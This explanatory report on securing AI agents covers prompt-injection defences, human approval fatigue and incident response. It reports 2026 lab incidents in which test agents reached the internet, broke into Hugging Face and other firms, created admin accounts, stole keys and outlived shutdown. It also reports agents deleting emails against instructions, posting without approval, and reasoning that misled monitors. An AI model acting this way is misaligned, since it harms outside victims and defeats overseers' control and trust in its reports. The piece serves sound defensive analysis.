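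These numbers do not measure how often a real agent would leak data. The researchers chose harmless goals to test whether a model follows outside instructions at all, and a model that would enter a false heart rate might refuse to send passport numbers. They also switched off the protections that Google runs outside its models. In a smaller test with those protections on, a different AI attacker succeeded against an older Gemini model in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries. The attackers received a score after every attempt, which outsiders normally don't. But the maintenance agent replies to every ticket, so an attacker with a hotel login would get some feedback and could keep rewording the request.

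### Limits that do not depend on the model

Dziemian and colleagues and Kurakin and colleagues both conclude that training models to resist is not enough. The alternative is to assume that planted text will sometimes work and design the system so that it can do little harm. David C's post recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading the Bruges ticket, an agent could do only what the guesthouse could. It could read the guesthouse's own tickets but could not deploy code, which is most of what a maintenance agent is for.

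Another rule is to remove one part of the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and communication with the outside. An agent with only two of the three can't easily leak data to a stranger. The maintenance agent needs hotels' text, but the firm could take away other hotels' data or have the agent write drafts for a person to send. Removing outside communication is harder, because an agent may have ways to send data out that nobody recognizes. In the EchoLeak case, Copilot had no tool for emailing strangers, but data left when the employee's software tried to display an image. The rule also covers only leaks, so it would not stop a ticket from steering the agent into a harmful change to the code.

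**CaMeL** keeps outsiders' text away from the part of the agent that makes the plan. It comes from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich and builds on an earlier idea of Willison's. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, handles any outside text that the program passes to it. Suppose the engineer asks the agent to tell a hotel which release of its product is the latest. The program might look like this:

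```
ticket  = read_ticket(4127)
product = ask_second_model("Which product is this about?", ticket)
version = latest_release(product)
post_reply(4127, version)
```

The first model finished writing this program before anyone opened the ticket, so nothing in the ticket can add a line to it. A sentence planted in the ticket might still make the second model name the wrong product, which would give the hotel a useless answer. The software that runs the program also tracks where each value came from, so it can refuse to send private data to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

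Many of the maintenance agent's tasks don't fit this scheme. If the engineer says "fix whatever ticket 4127 reports", the first model has to write a program to fix a fault it can't read about.

**Information-flow control** lets the agent read outside text but then restricts what it can do. Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES that attaches two labels to every piece of data. One shows whether the data is trusted, and anything that draws on untrusted data becomes untrusted as well. The other lists who may read the data. When the agent combines two items, only people on both lists may read the result. With the Bruges ticket and an invoice from Porto, the sum is short:

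```
{firm's staff, Bruges} ∩ {firm's staff, Porto} = {firm's staff}
```

Bruges isn't on the combined list, so ordinary code blocks the reply. For actions with serious consequences, such as deployment, a typical rule requires the decision to come from a context free of untrusted text. Like CaMeL, FIDES can hide outside text from its planning model. The model can still read the hidden text, but it can't take such actions afterwards.

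With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Clever wording doesn't help an attacker, because the rules take no account of it, but they do depend on correct labels. If someone at the firm labels hotels' tickets as trusted because they come from paying customers, the rules no longer protect against the Bruges ticket.

### The price in unfinished tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, measured CaMeL's effect with five models of varying strength. In a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, it cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, the share that agents completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models seem to cope better with planning without seeing the data. GPT-5.5 had resisted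 every attack in the test even without CaMeL, so for that model the experiment shows fewer completed tasks and no visible benefit. The attacks were fixed, however, and a determined attacker would probably have produced different results.

The attacks that still got through CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent fetched a summary of job applicants from a database and included it in its instructions to a second agent, which handled messages. The second agent trusted all of the instructions, including a sentence that someone had planted in the database, and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. All three agents in the demonstration ran CaMeL, which protected each agent's own plan, but the researchers had set no rules on who could receive which data. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass data separately from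 instructions. No attacks then succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell by another 3.2 points. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical analysis of such systems, reports other weaknesses in CaMeL and finds that some kinds of task are possible only if the designer relaxes the protection.

Estimates of how much information-flow control lowers agents' performance vary more widely. FIDES's mechanism for hiding text lowered its results by 6.3% even with its rules switched off. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss from defences of this type at up to 30% on AgentDojo. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found a larger loss. Agents completed 83.7% of tasks with only AgentDojo's built-in defence, 62.5% under a rule based on where data came from, and 33.2% under FIDES's label rules. The last figure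 may understate FIDES's performance, because the test ran its rules in a different system, perhaps without all of its ways of hiding text.

Kolluri and colleagues, who also work at Microsoft, think such comparisons are unfair in another way. The comparisons count a blocked action as a failed task, although the harness could ask a person to approve it, as many agents without these defences already do for every risky action. Basic labels reduced these interruptions by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. An agent that knew the rules and planned around them interrupted people up to 1.9 times less often than FIDES. Counting interruptions seems fairer for a company whose staff already approve an agent's actions one by one, but it is less relevant to one that wants the agent to work unattended overnight.

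Labels also spread through an agent's work and to any other agent it talks to. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this over thousands of invented tasks, with no AI model involved. Layouts that route all messages through a central agent did worst, because that agent picks up every label. Direct links between agents helped, as did giving only a few agents the sensitive tools. Even the ideal layout lost some usefulness, so the researchers conclude that these systems need a controlled way to remove a label. In an office, a person might confirm that a two-line description of a fault contains no guest's details before its label is removed.

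The hotel-software firm could get part of the benefit by using a form. A model with no tools would read each ticket and fill in fixed fields, such as the product, the screen, the date the guest entered and the date that appeared. Costa and colleagues restrict their second model's output similarly. The agent with access to the code would see only the form, and since no field accepts a sentence, a planted instruction could not reach it. An attacker could still report a fault that doesn't exist. The February checkout fault would fit the form, but a fault that shows up only in a screenshot might not, and an engineer would then have to read the ticket.

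## Does human approval keep an agent within its task?

An approval request is the most common way to keep a person involved in an agent's work. The harness pauses before an action and asks the user to click "allow" or "deny".

Official guidance relies heavily on human approval. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organisations to keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. NIST's design tenets call for human involvement when the stakes rise, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A human approver can judge an action against the purpose of the task, which permissions can't capture. The engineer who assigned ticket 4127, for example, knows that deleting the failing tests is not a fix. Approval also gives the firm a named person who agreed to the action.

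### What the person needs

Approval works only if the engineer understands the action, has time to judge it, and can refuse. Understanding the action can be hard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper covers 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

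AWS advises companies to give reviewers a set time to decide and enough context, including the likely consequences. An engineer who refuses may have to do the work by hand. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), half of the 203 developers surveyed sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

For approval to work, a refusal also has to stop the agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected OpenClaw to her Gmail account and told it to confirm before taking any action. It began deleting her emails anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and ran to her computer, according to her account quoted in Gupta's *Meta AI agent goes rogue, leaks sensitive company and user data*. A harness that held every deletion until she approved it would have enforced her instruction.

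### Approval fatigue

In an August post, NIST warns against relying too heavily on approval, even when the harness enforces it. Agents often need new data or tools partway through a task, so it is tempting to have them ask the user each time. NIST compares this to a known attack on login systems, in which an intruder sends a victim login prompts until the victim approves one. People who are asked too often similarly learn to click "allow" to keep the work moving. Their clicks are then no longer good evidence that anybody made a decision, which undermines the accountability that approval was meant to provide.

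The prompts in a login attack are all illegitimate, but most of an agent's requests are fine and the user is right to approve them. That probably makes the habit of approving harder to break.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026). *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a figure of 97% by August. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed them or told the program not to ask again about commands.

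If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The better test is how people respond to a bad request. Anthropic ran this test with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue made things worse, but most testers missed the command even when they were fresh.

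Anthropic used this result to justify replacing prompts with its own automated check. The testers were also in a test environment with none of their own systems or data at risk, and engineers running a live booking system might do better.

People did better in an experiment with 113 participants from outside the software industry, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions. They let about 40% through even though there were only 18 requests, all in plain language.

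In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of software workers by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but most said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than others.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its other actions carefully. Wu and colleagues found that among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after adjusting for how much people used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise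 only because heavy users hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review. Developers who read the line-by-line record of code changes were more selective about destructive commands and secret files, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

### The Meta incident

People can also trust an agent's advice too readily when there is no approval prompt. Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people monitored automation less closely when busy with other tasks, and in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to think it secure.

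In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent's answer was meant for that engineer alone, but the agent posted it on the forum without approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours people at Meta could see company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

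This account comes from The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) and The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. The Information reported the incident first, after seeing internal messages and an incident report. Neither article describes the advice. Meta confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

A person could have stepped in before the agent posted its answer or before the employee acted on it. Approval before posting might have stopped the answer from spreading, if the engineer had recognised it as wrong. The agent changed no settings, so the exposure came entirely from the employee's own access, and tighter permissions for the agent on company data would have made no difference. The employee knew the advice came from a bot, because the post had a disclaimer and the employee acknowledged this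 in a reply.

Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had known better or done other checks. That is true, and a human colleague could have posted the same wrong answer. But people usually ask for advice on things they can't judge themselves. The engineer could refuse to act on the advice, and presumably had time to think, but didn't know enough to see the mistake. A second person's review of the change itself, which CM-3 already requires, would have had a better chance of catching it. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether Meta had such a review for this change.

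### The load on one reviewer

Suppose the hotel-software firm's maintenance agent makes 400 tool calls a day while working on 20 tickets. Yan's participants took 142 seconds to decide on 18 requests, or about 8 seconds each. At that speed, an engineer would need 53 minutes a day to approve every call (400 × 8 = 3,200 seconds). If the engineer opens the file and spends two minutes thinking about each request, approving one agent's calls takes more than 13 hours.

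The firm can cut approval requests in several ways. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that approval prompts fell by 84% when an agent could act freely inside a sandbox. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of almost a million tool calls were irreversible. Applying these figures to the maintenance agent gives the following rough workloads.

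| When the harness asks | Requests a day | At 8 seconds each | At 2 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before every tool call | 400 | 53 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| When an action would leave the sandbox | 64 | 9 minutes | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| Once per ticket, to approve a plan | 20 | 3 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Before an irreversible action | 3 | Under a minute | 6 minutes |

The figure in the last row is too low for this firm. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and the maintenance agent sends a reply on every ticket, so there would be at least 20 approval requests a day, about as many as with approving plans. The 0.8% also comes from an AI model judging each call separately, so it doesn't account for harmful combinations of calls.

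### Asking less often

**Approving a plan** gives the engineer one thing to read before the work starts. For ticket 4127, the plan might be to change the checkout folder, run its tests, deploy one product and reply to the hotel that filed the ticket. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they seem to read the plans. Many of the plan rejections are probably about design rather than safety, though. NIST also mentions approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce fatigue.

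A plan limits the agent only if the harness turns it into rules, for example by refusing to deploy any product the plan doesn't name. If the fault is in the shared calendar library, the agent must then submit a new plan, and the engineer is more likely to read that request because it is unusual. But nobody can plan a repair in detail before finding the fault. The agent may also write its plan after reading a hostile ticket, and a step such as "Compare with recent invoices from other hotels" would look like a sensible diagnostic step that a busy engineer might well approve.

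Standing rules are a more general form of advance approval, and they did badly in Yan's experiment. One group of participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the agent was about to act. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions.

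**Approval by reversibility** saves the person's attention for actions that nobody can undo. AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting actions by impact and reversibility into those the agent can take alone, those it must notify someone about, and those that need approval. An action's category depends on how a company has set up its systems, since deleting a database is far less serious if a separate backup exists. The maintenance agent should ask for approval just before it sends a reply, since searching old tickets does no damage until the results leave the firm. The prompt would have to show the attachment itself. An engineer would have a fair chance of noticing that forty guests' passport numbers were about to go to Leeds if the prompt showed them, but would be unlikely to notice if it read only "post reply with 1 image".

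**A second automated check** takes over the routine decisions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model examines risky kinds of action before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return, so an instruction planted in a ticket doesn't reach it directly. In Anthropic's March tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In the later experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

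What happens after the check finds a problem matters a great deal. One group in Yan's experiment had an automated reviewer that referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them and blocked slightly fewer than people who reviewed everything. Claude Code's check blocks the action and leaves the agent to find another way, and it refers decisions to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI reports that with a similar reviewer, sessions of its coding agent, Codex, stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and they may have the attention to do so once the routine prompts are gone.

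Delaying the permanent effects of an agent's actions makes it less important to get each decision right beforehand. Railway's soft delete does this. The hotel-software firm could keep the previous version of each product ready to restore, and hold the agent's replies for fifteen minutes before sending them. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, 19% of the answers mentioned limiting or undoing the damage from mistakes.

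A delay helps only if someone reads the held replies before they go out. Otherwise the Porto screenshot is still sent, just fifteen minutes late. A hotel with guests waiting at the front desk will also want its replies sooner, so the firm would probably let the engineer release urgent ones early, and each release is another approval.

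## Can an organisation detect, trace and contain what an agent did?

Suppose nobody reads the held reply, and the screenshot with forty guests' passport numbers goes out to Leeds. Three weeks later the hotel in Porto hears about it and phones the firm, which has to find out which agent sent the image, on whose behalf and why, and what else it has sent since.

### What the logs record

The evidence sits in several systems, some of which belong to other companies.

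| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The support desk's log | The agent's account opened a Porto ticket and replied to Leeds, with the times | Which run of the agent this was, and why it picked that attachment |
| The repository's and cloud provider's logs | Code changes and deployments around the same time | Whether the engineer or the agent made a change under the engineer's login |
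| Network and laptop monitoring | Connections to the support desk and the model provider | Anything odd, because the agent connects to both all day |
| The harness's history | The ticket, the model's requests and the tools' results | Whatever the harness dropped to shorten the text, or the agent later deleted |
| The model provider's records | The text that went to the model, and its replies | Possibly everything, if the firm's contract gives it no access |

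Delegation tokens can add the agent, the person and the ticket number to the services' logs. But the services still record only requests, and the instruction behind a request appears only in the text the model received. The firm therefore needs the harness to save that text in full, along with the model's version, every tool call and its result, and the calls that the harness refused. Refused calls can show that an agent tried several routes before one worked. The harness should save all of this to storage that the agent can't change.

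Such a record is itself sensitive, since the history of the Porto run would contain the passport numbers again. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents saw the same tension between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the information in them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents.

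### Break-ins during laboratory tests

The best evidence on detection comes from AI laboratories, which probably record their tests in more detail than most companies record what their agents do. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all entered real outside systems during tests.

OpenAI has reported one such incident, the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic counts four, across seven separate runs. Its count leaves out a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers in that case had deliberately given the model internet access. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reports one case at Meta, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first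 known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) reports Google's. That makes eight incidents if the three Google breaches count as one, and ten if they count separately.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, cites much higher tallies of about 30 and more than 80. The laboratories' own reports don't support such totals for break-ins during tests, so they probably include other kinds of event.

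### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents could still fetch software packages from Artifactory, an internally hosted package store with internet access. They found flaws that let them make Artifactory send other requests for them, so it used its own authority on behalf of agents that had none, as Hardy's compiler did for its user.

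The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12–26 May | Left each other notes in Artifactory during training runs, then used it to reach the internet | One team saw some of this, but the people who led the response in July did not grasp its significance |
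| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the network. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the service, blocked the known flaw and resumed the tests |
| 8–13 July | Returned to the internet through other flaws and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
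| 17 July | Were still active inside OpenAI's research network | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion it had just announced affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Took over a research cluster at OpenAI | An alert about unusual identity-related requests led to an investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July |

The alert on 19 July came eleven days after the agents regained internet access. Nine days after its first production credentials leaked, Hugging Face learned that OpenAI's agents were probably involved. By then it had detected the intruders itself, begun replacing credentials and reported the break-in to the police. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, Hugging Face described an autonomous agent system but said it did not know which model was behind it.

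The two companies made the connection by comparing records. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and, in its own investigation, had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, took credentials for its cloud, database and messaging systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. The agents also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open, and stored their files using a leaked login belonging to someone at another company. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

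Staff had treated an alert on 27 June as a by-product of a hacking test, and one on 5 July as an intrusion into a single service, which they repaired. OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which AI reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, and somebody would still have had to decide to stop the test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, which may matter more than the improved monitoring.

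To trace the attack from its side, Hugging Face had to go through more than 17,000 logged events. The company first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. A firm that plans to use AI to investigate agents should probably check beforehand whether its provider will allow it.

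### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own test records. In each incident it found, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models did not need to break out of anything to reach the internet. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew that the connection was open.

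According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 did the worst damage when it attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. Over four runs, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that it had also deleted records.

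Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store of Python software. PyPI removed the package after about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's live database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

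Anthropic began its review and stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, had identified three incidents by the next day, and notified the companies on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic could reach only two of the three companies at first, and neither had noticed anything. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January but was found only in August, because the first search relied on an AI agent and missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no other case as serious.

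Anthropic had these transcripts all along, including the models' reasoning, so it could reconstruct events months later, but nobody had read them closely enough at the time. The hotel-software firm would learn of its leak from Porto for much the same reason.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

In July, Anthropic concluded from Claude's written reasoning that Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that conclusion and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

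Anthropic tested those statements by showing each tool result from the PyPI run, without the rest of the conversation, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly said so in about 1% of cases. Researchers also paused the run at many points and asked whether its actions might do real harm. Mythos 5 admitted that they might 13% of the time, or 27% of the time if the question came as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it backed away from the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

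Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, but such reasoning can mislead investigators and monitors whether or not the model knows. When Anthropic tested new monitors for sabotage and recklessness in models' reasoning on the old transcripts, they missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The check in Claude Code's auto mode, which doesn't receive the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied closely.

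The hotel-software firm faces a more basic problem, because the maintenance agent's model has no memory of the day of the Porto reply. If the engineer asks why it attached the screenshot, the harness gives the model the saved history, and the model writes a likely explanation from it, much as an outside reader would. That explanation may be right, but a planted instruction in the history could shape it too.

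The reasoning that a model writes during a run is still worth keeping because it can contain admissions that are useful as evidence. For example, one of OpenAI's agents described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". But any reassuring explanation in the reasoning needs checking against the services' logs.

### Why running it again does not settle the matter

Investigators of ordinary software faults usually try to reproduce the fault, then apply a fix and try again. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* points out that this method assumes the same input always gives the same output, which is not true of AI systems. The provider may also have updated the model since the incident, and the tickets and files the agent read may have changed.

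Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack in the original run when it realised that its target was real. When researchers restarted it from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack on most attempts, so the original transcript alone makes the model look more cautious than it was. Small differences in the text also affect whether a model stops. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when nothing came after it, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed.

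Suppose the firm reruns the Leeds ticket ten times, and the agent never attaches the Porto screenshot. An agent that attached it in 26% of runs would still leave it out of all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the firm would need about 300 runs without the screenshot.

Reruns work much better for testing a rule outside the model. If the firm adds a rule that blocks other hotels' attachments, it can feed the harness the exact requests from the original run and check that the rule stops the reply. The rule is ordinary code, so one test reliably shows whether it works in that case.

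### Stopping an agent that holds keys elsewhere

Responders to a cyberattack often disconnect the affected machine from the network. This may not be enough for an agent, because it can act through several services. If the engineer shuts the laptop, the version of the maintenance agent that runs under service accounts keeps running. The deployment key still works for anyone who has a copy, and any account or scheduled job the agent created will remain after the agent is stopped.

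OpenAI's first clean-up shows how a narrow repair can fail. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 5 and 6 July, but within about two days the agents had regained internet access through different flaws. On 13 July they stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its administrator tokens. A copy of the key ended up in storage that needed no login, and on 19 July agents running a different model found the copy and used it to create a new administrator token. OpenAI notes that agents able to create new credentials did not need to leave a program running on the target.

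The second clean-up was much larger. On 20 July OpenAI disabled 311 Artifactory repositories the agents had used to exchange messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and blocked outbound network access. It reported that the family of research models had been shut down by 23 July, but found another copy in use on 29 July. At Hugging Face, the intruders' activity ended on 13 July after the security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

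The hotel-software firm could base its containment plan on the list of the agent's six credentials. It would suspend the agent's accounts, revoke the support-desk and repository tokens, and replace the deployment key, the model-provider key and the database password that the deployment key exposes. Then it would check each service for accounts, keys and jobs that the agent had set up. Revoking the engineer's login would be awkward because it would lock out the person the firm most needs during the incident. The firm would also copy the harness's history before anyone wiped the machine.

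### The October 2026 key practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents in which agents escape their operators' control during training and testing. It builds on SP 800-61, NIST's main guide to incident response, and groups ten practices into five stages. The table compares these stages with OpenAI's case, using the National Law Review's account of the guidance.

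| Stage | What the agencies advise | OpenAI in summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare (practices 1–2) | Give agents minimal access, send their connections through a monitored gateway, and expect them to find misconfigurations | Many runs shared one Artifactory credential, and Artifactory became the way out |
| Detect (3–4) | Monitor the model, harness, host machine and network, and test the monitors | Signs of trouble in May did not reach the people who needed them |
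| Respond (5–6) | Save the evidence, shut down the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents | The test continued after the alert on 27 June |
| Recover (7) | Restart only after checking that the controls work and would have caught the incident | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were online again on 8 July |
| Report (8–10) | Tell affected parties and the government, and the public where appropriate | OpenAI told Hugging Face the day after the decisive alert, and the public a day later |

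The agencies' advice fits the case closely, though they could draw on the summer's incidents. Some of the advice is specific to AI, such as that operators should treat a model's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it, and have people verify key facts with help from models outside the original model's family. That seems wise, given that a model's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitors. The agencies also want recovery from a training incident to avoid reinforcing the behaviour or teaching the model to hide it.

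### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These rules can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

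US law defines an incident as an event that jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates the law, security policies or acceptable-use rules (44 U.S.C. § 3552(b)(2)). The National Law Review distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, in which the system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. The Hugging Face break-in was both, a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. Because the legal definition includes policy violations, it arguably already covers some misbehaving agents, but a company whose procedures are designed to detect intruders may not think to open a case when an agent misbehaves.

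An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If a thief's ticket makes the maintenance agent send out other hotels' invoices, the agencies treat the agent as instructed, so the leak is not primarily a control incident. If the agent sends Leeds the Porto screenshot without being directed to, the leak may be a control incident. The distinction helps in choosing a long-term remedy, since the firm has to deal with an attacker in the first case and only its own agent in the second. But in the first hours the two leaks would look alike in the support desk's log, and the cause is the hardest thing to establish, so the firm would do better to contain both in the same way and classify them later.

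Some of the laboratory cases are also hard to classify. OpenAI's agents sometimes acted on messages from other agents. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. The second agent was not the operator, and whether it was an adversary is debatable. Anthropic's models were instructed to attack a target and given no stated limits on where to look, so their attacks on real companies were uninstructed only if there was an implicit rule against them.

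The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", as The Vanguard USA quotes CISA. Companies that only deploy agents can use the practices too, but a firm of sixty people can't inspect a model's weights or rebuild it from a clean copy, so it will have to choose the ones that apply.

The guidance gives victims less help. The agencies tell operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. But the operator has to notice the compromise first, and two of the companies in Anthropic's cases had noticed nothing either. Parnes, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, criticises the guidance for neglecting victims and for leaving identity records out of its monitoring layers. Mitiga has a commercial interest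 in such concerns, but OpenAI's case supports the point about identity, because the alert that finally exposed the intrusion concerned unusual identity-related requests. A victim company can see neither the model nor the harness, and may see only a valid credential being used in unusual ways. The agencies advise revoking any credentials the agent used, so the gap is mainly in detection.

### NIST's plans for incident response

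NIST first published SP 800-61, its main incident guide, in 2004 and released the third revision in 2025, according to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026). NIST's Internal Report 8621, published in November 2026, summarises the May workshop and sets out the changes NIST intends to make. It warns that the usual stages of incident response "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI". Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, likewise finds that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately cover decisions whose reasons nobody can observe.

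Most of the gaps the report describes were also exposed by the laboratory incidents. Workshop participants wanted records of an agent's reasoning and tool use, better management of the accounts agents hold, and containment that covers an agent's permissions as well as its machine. These are participants' views, but the workshop took place before most of the laboratories had disclosed anything, which makes the overlap more convincing.

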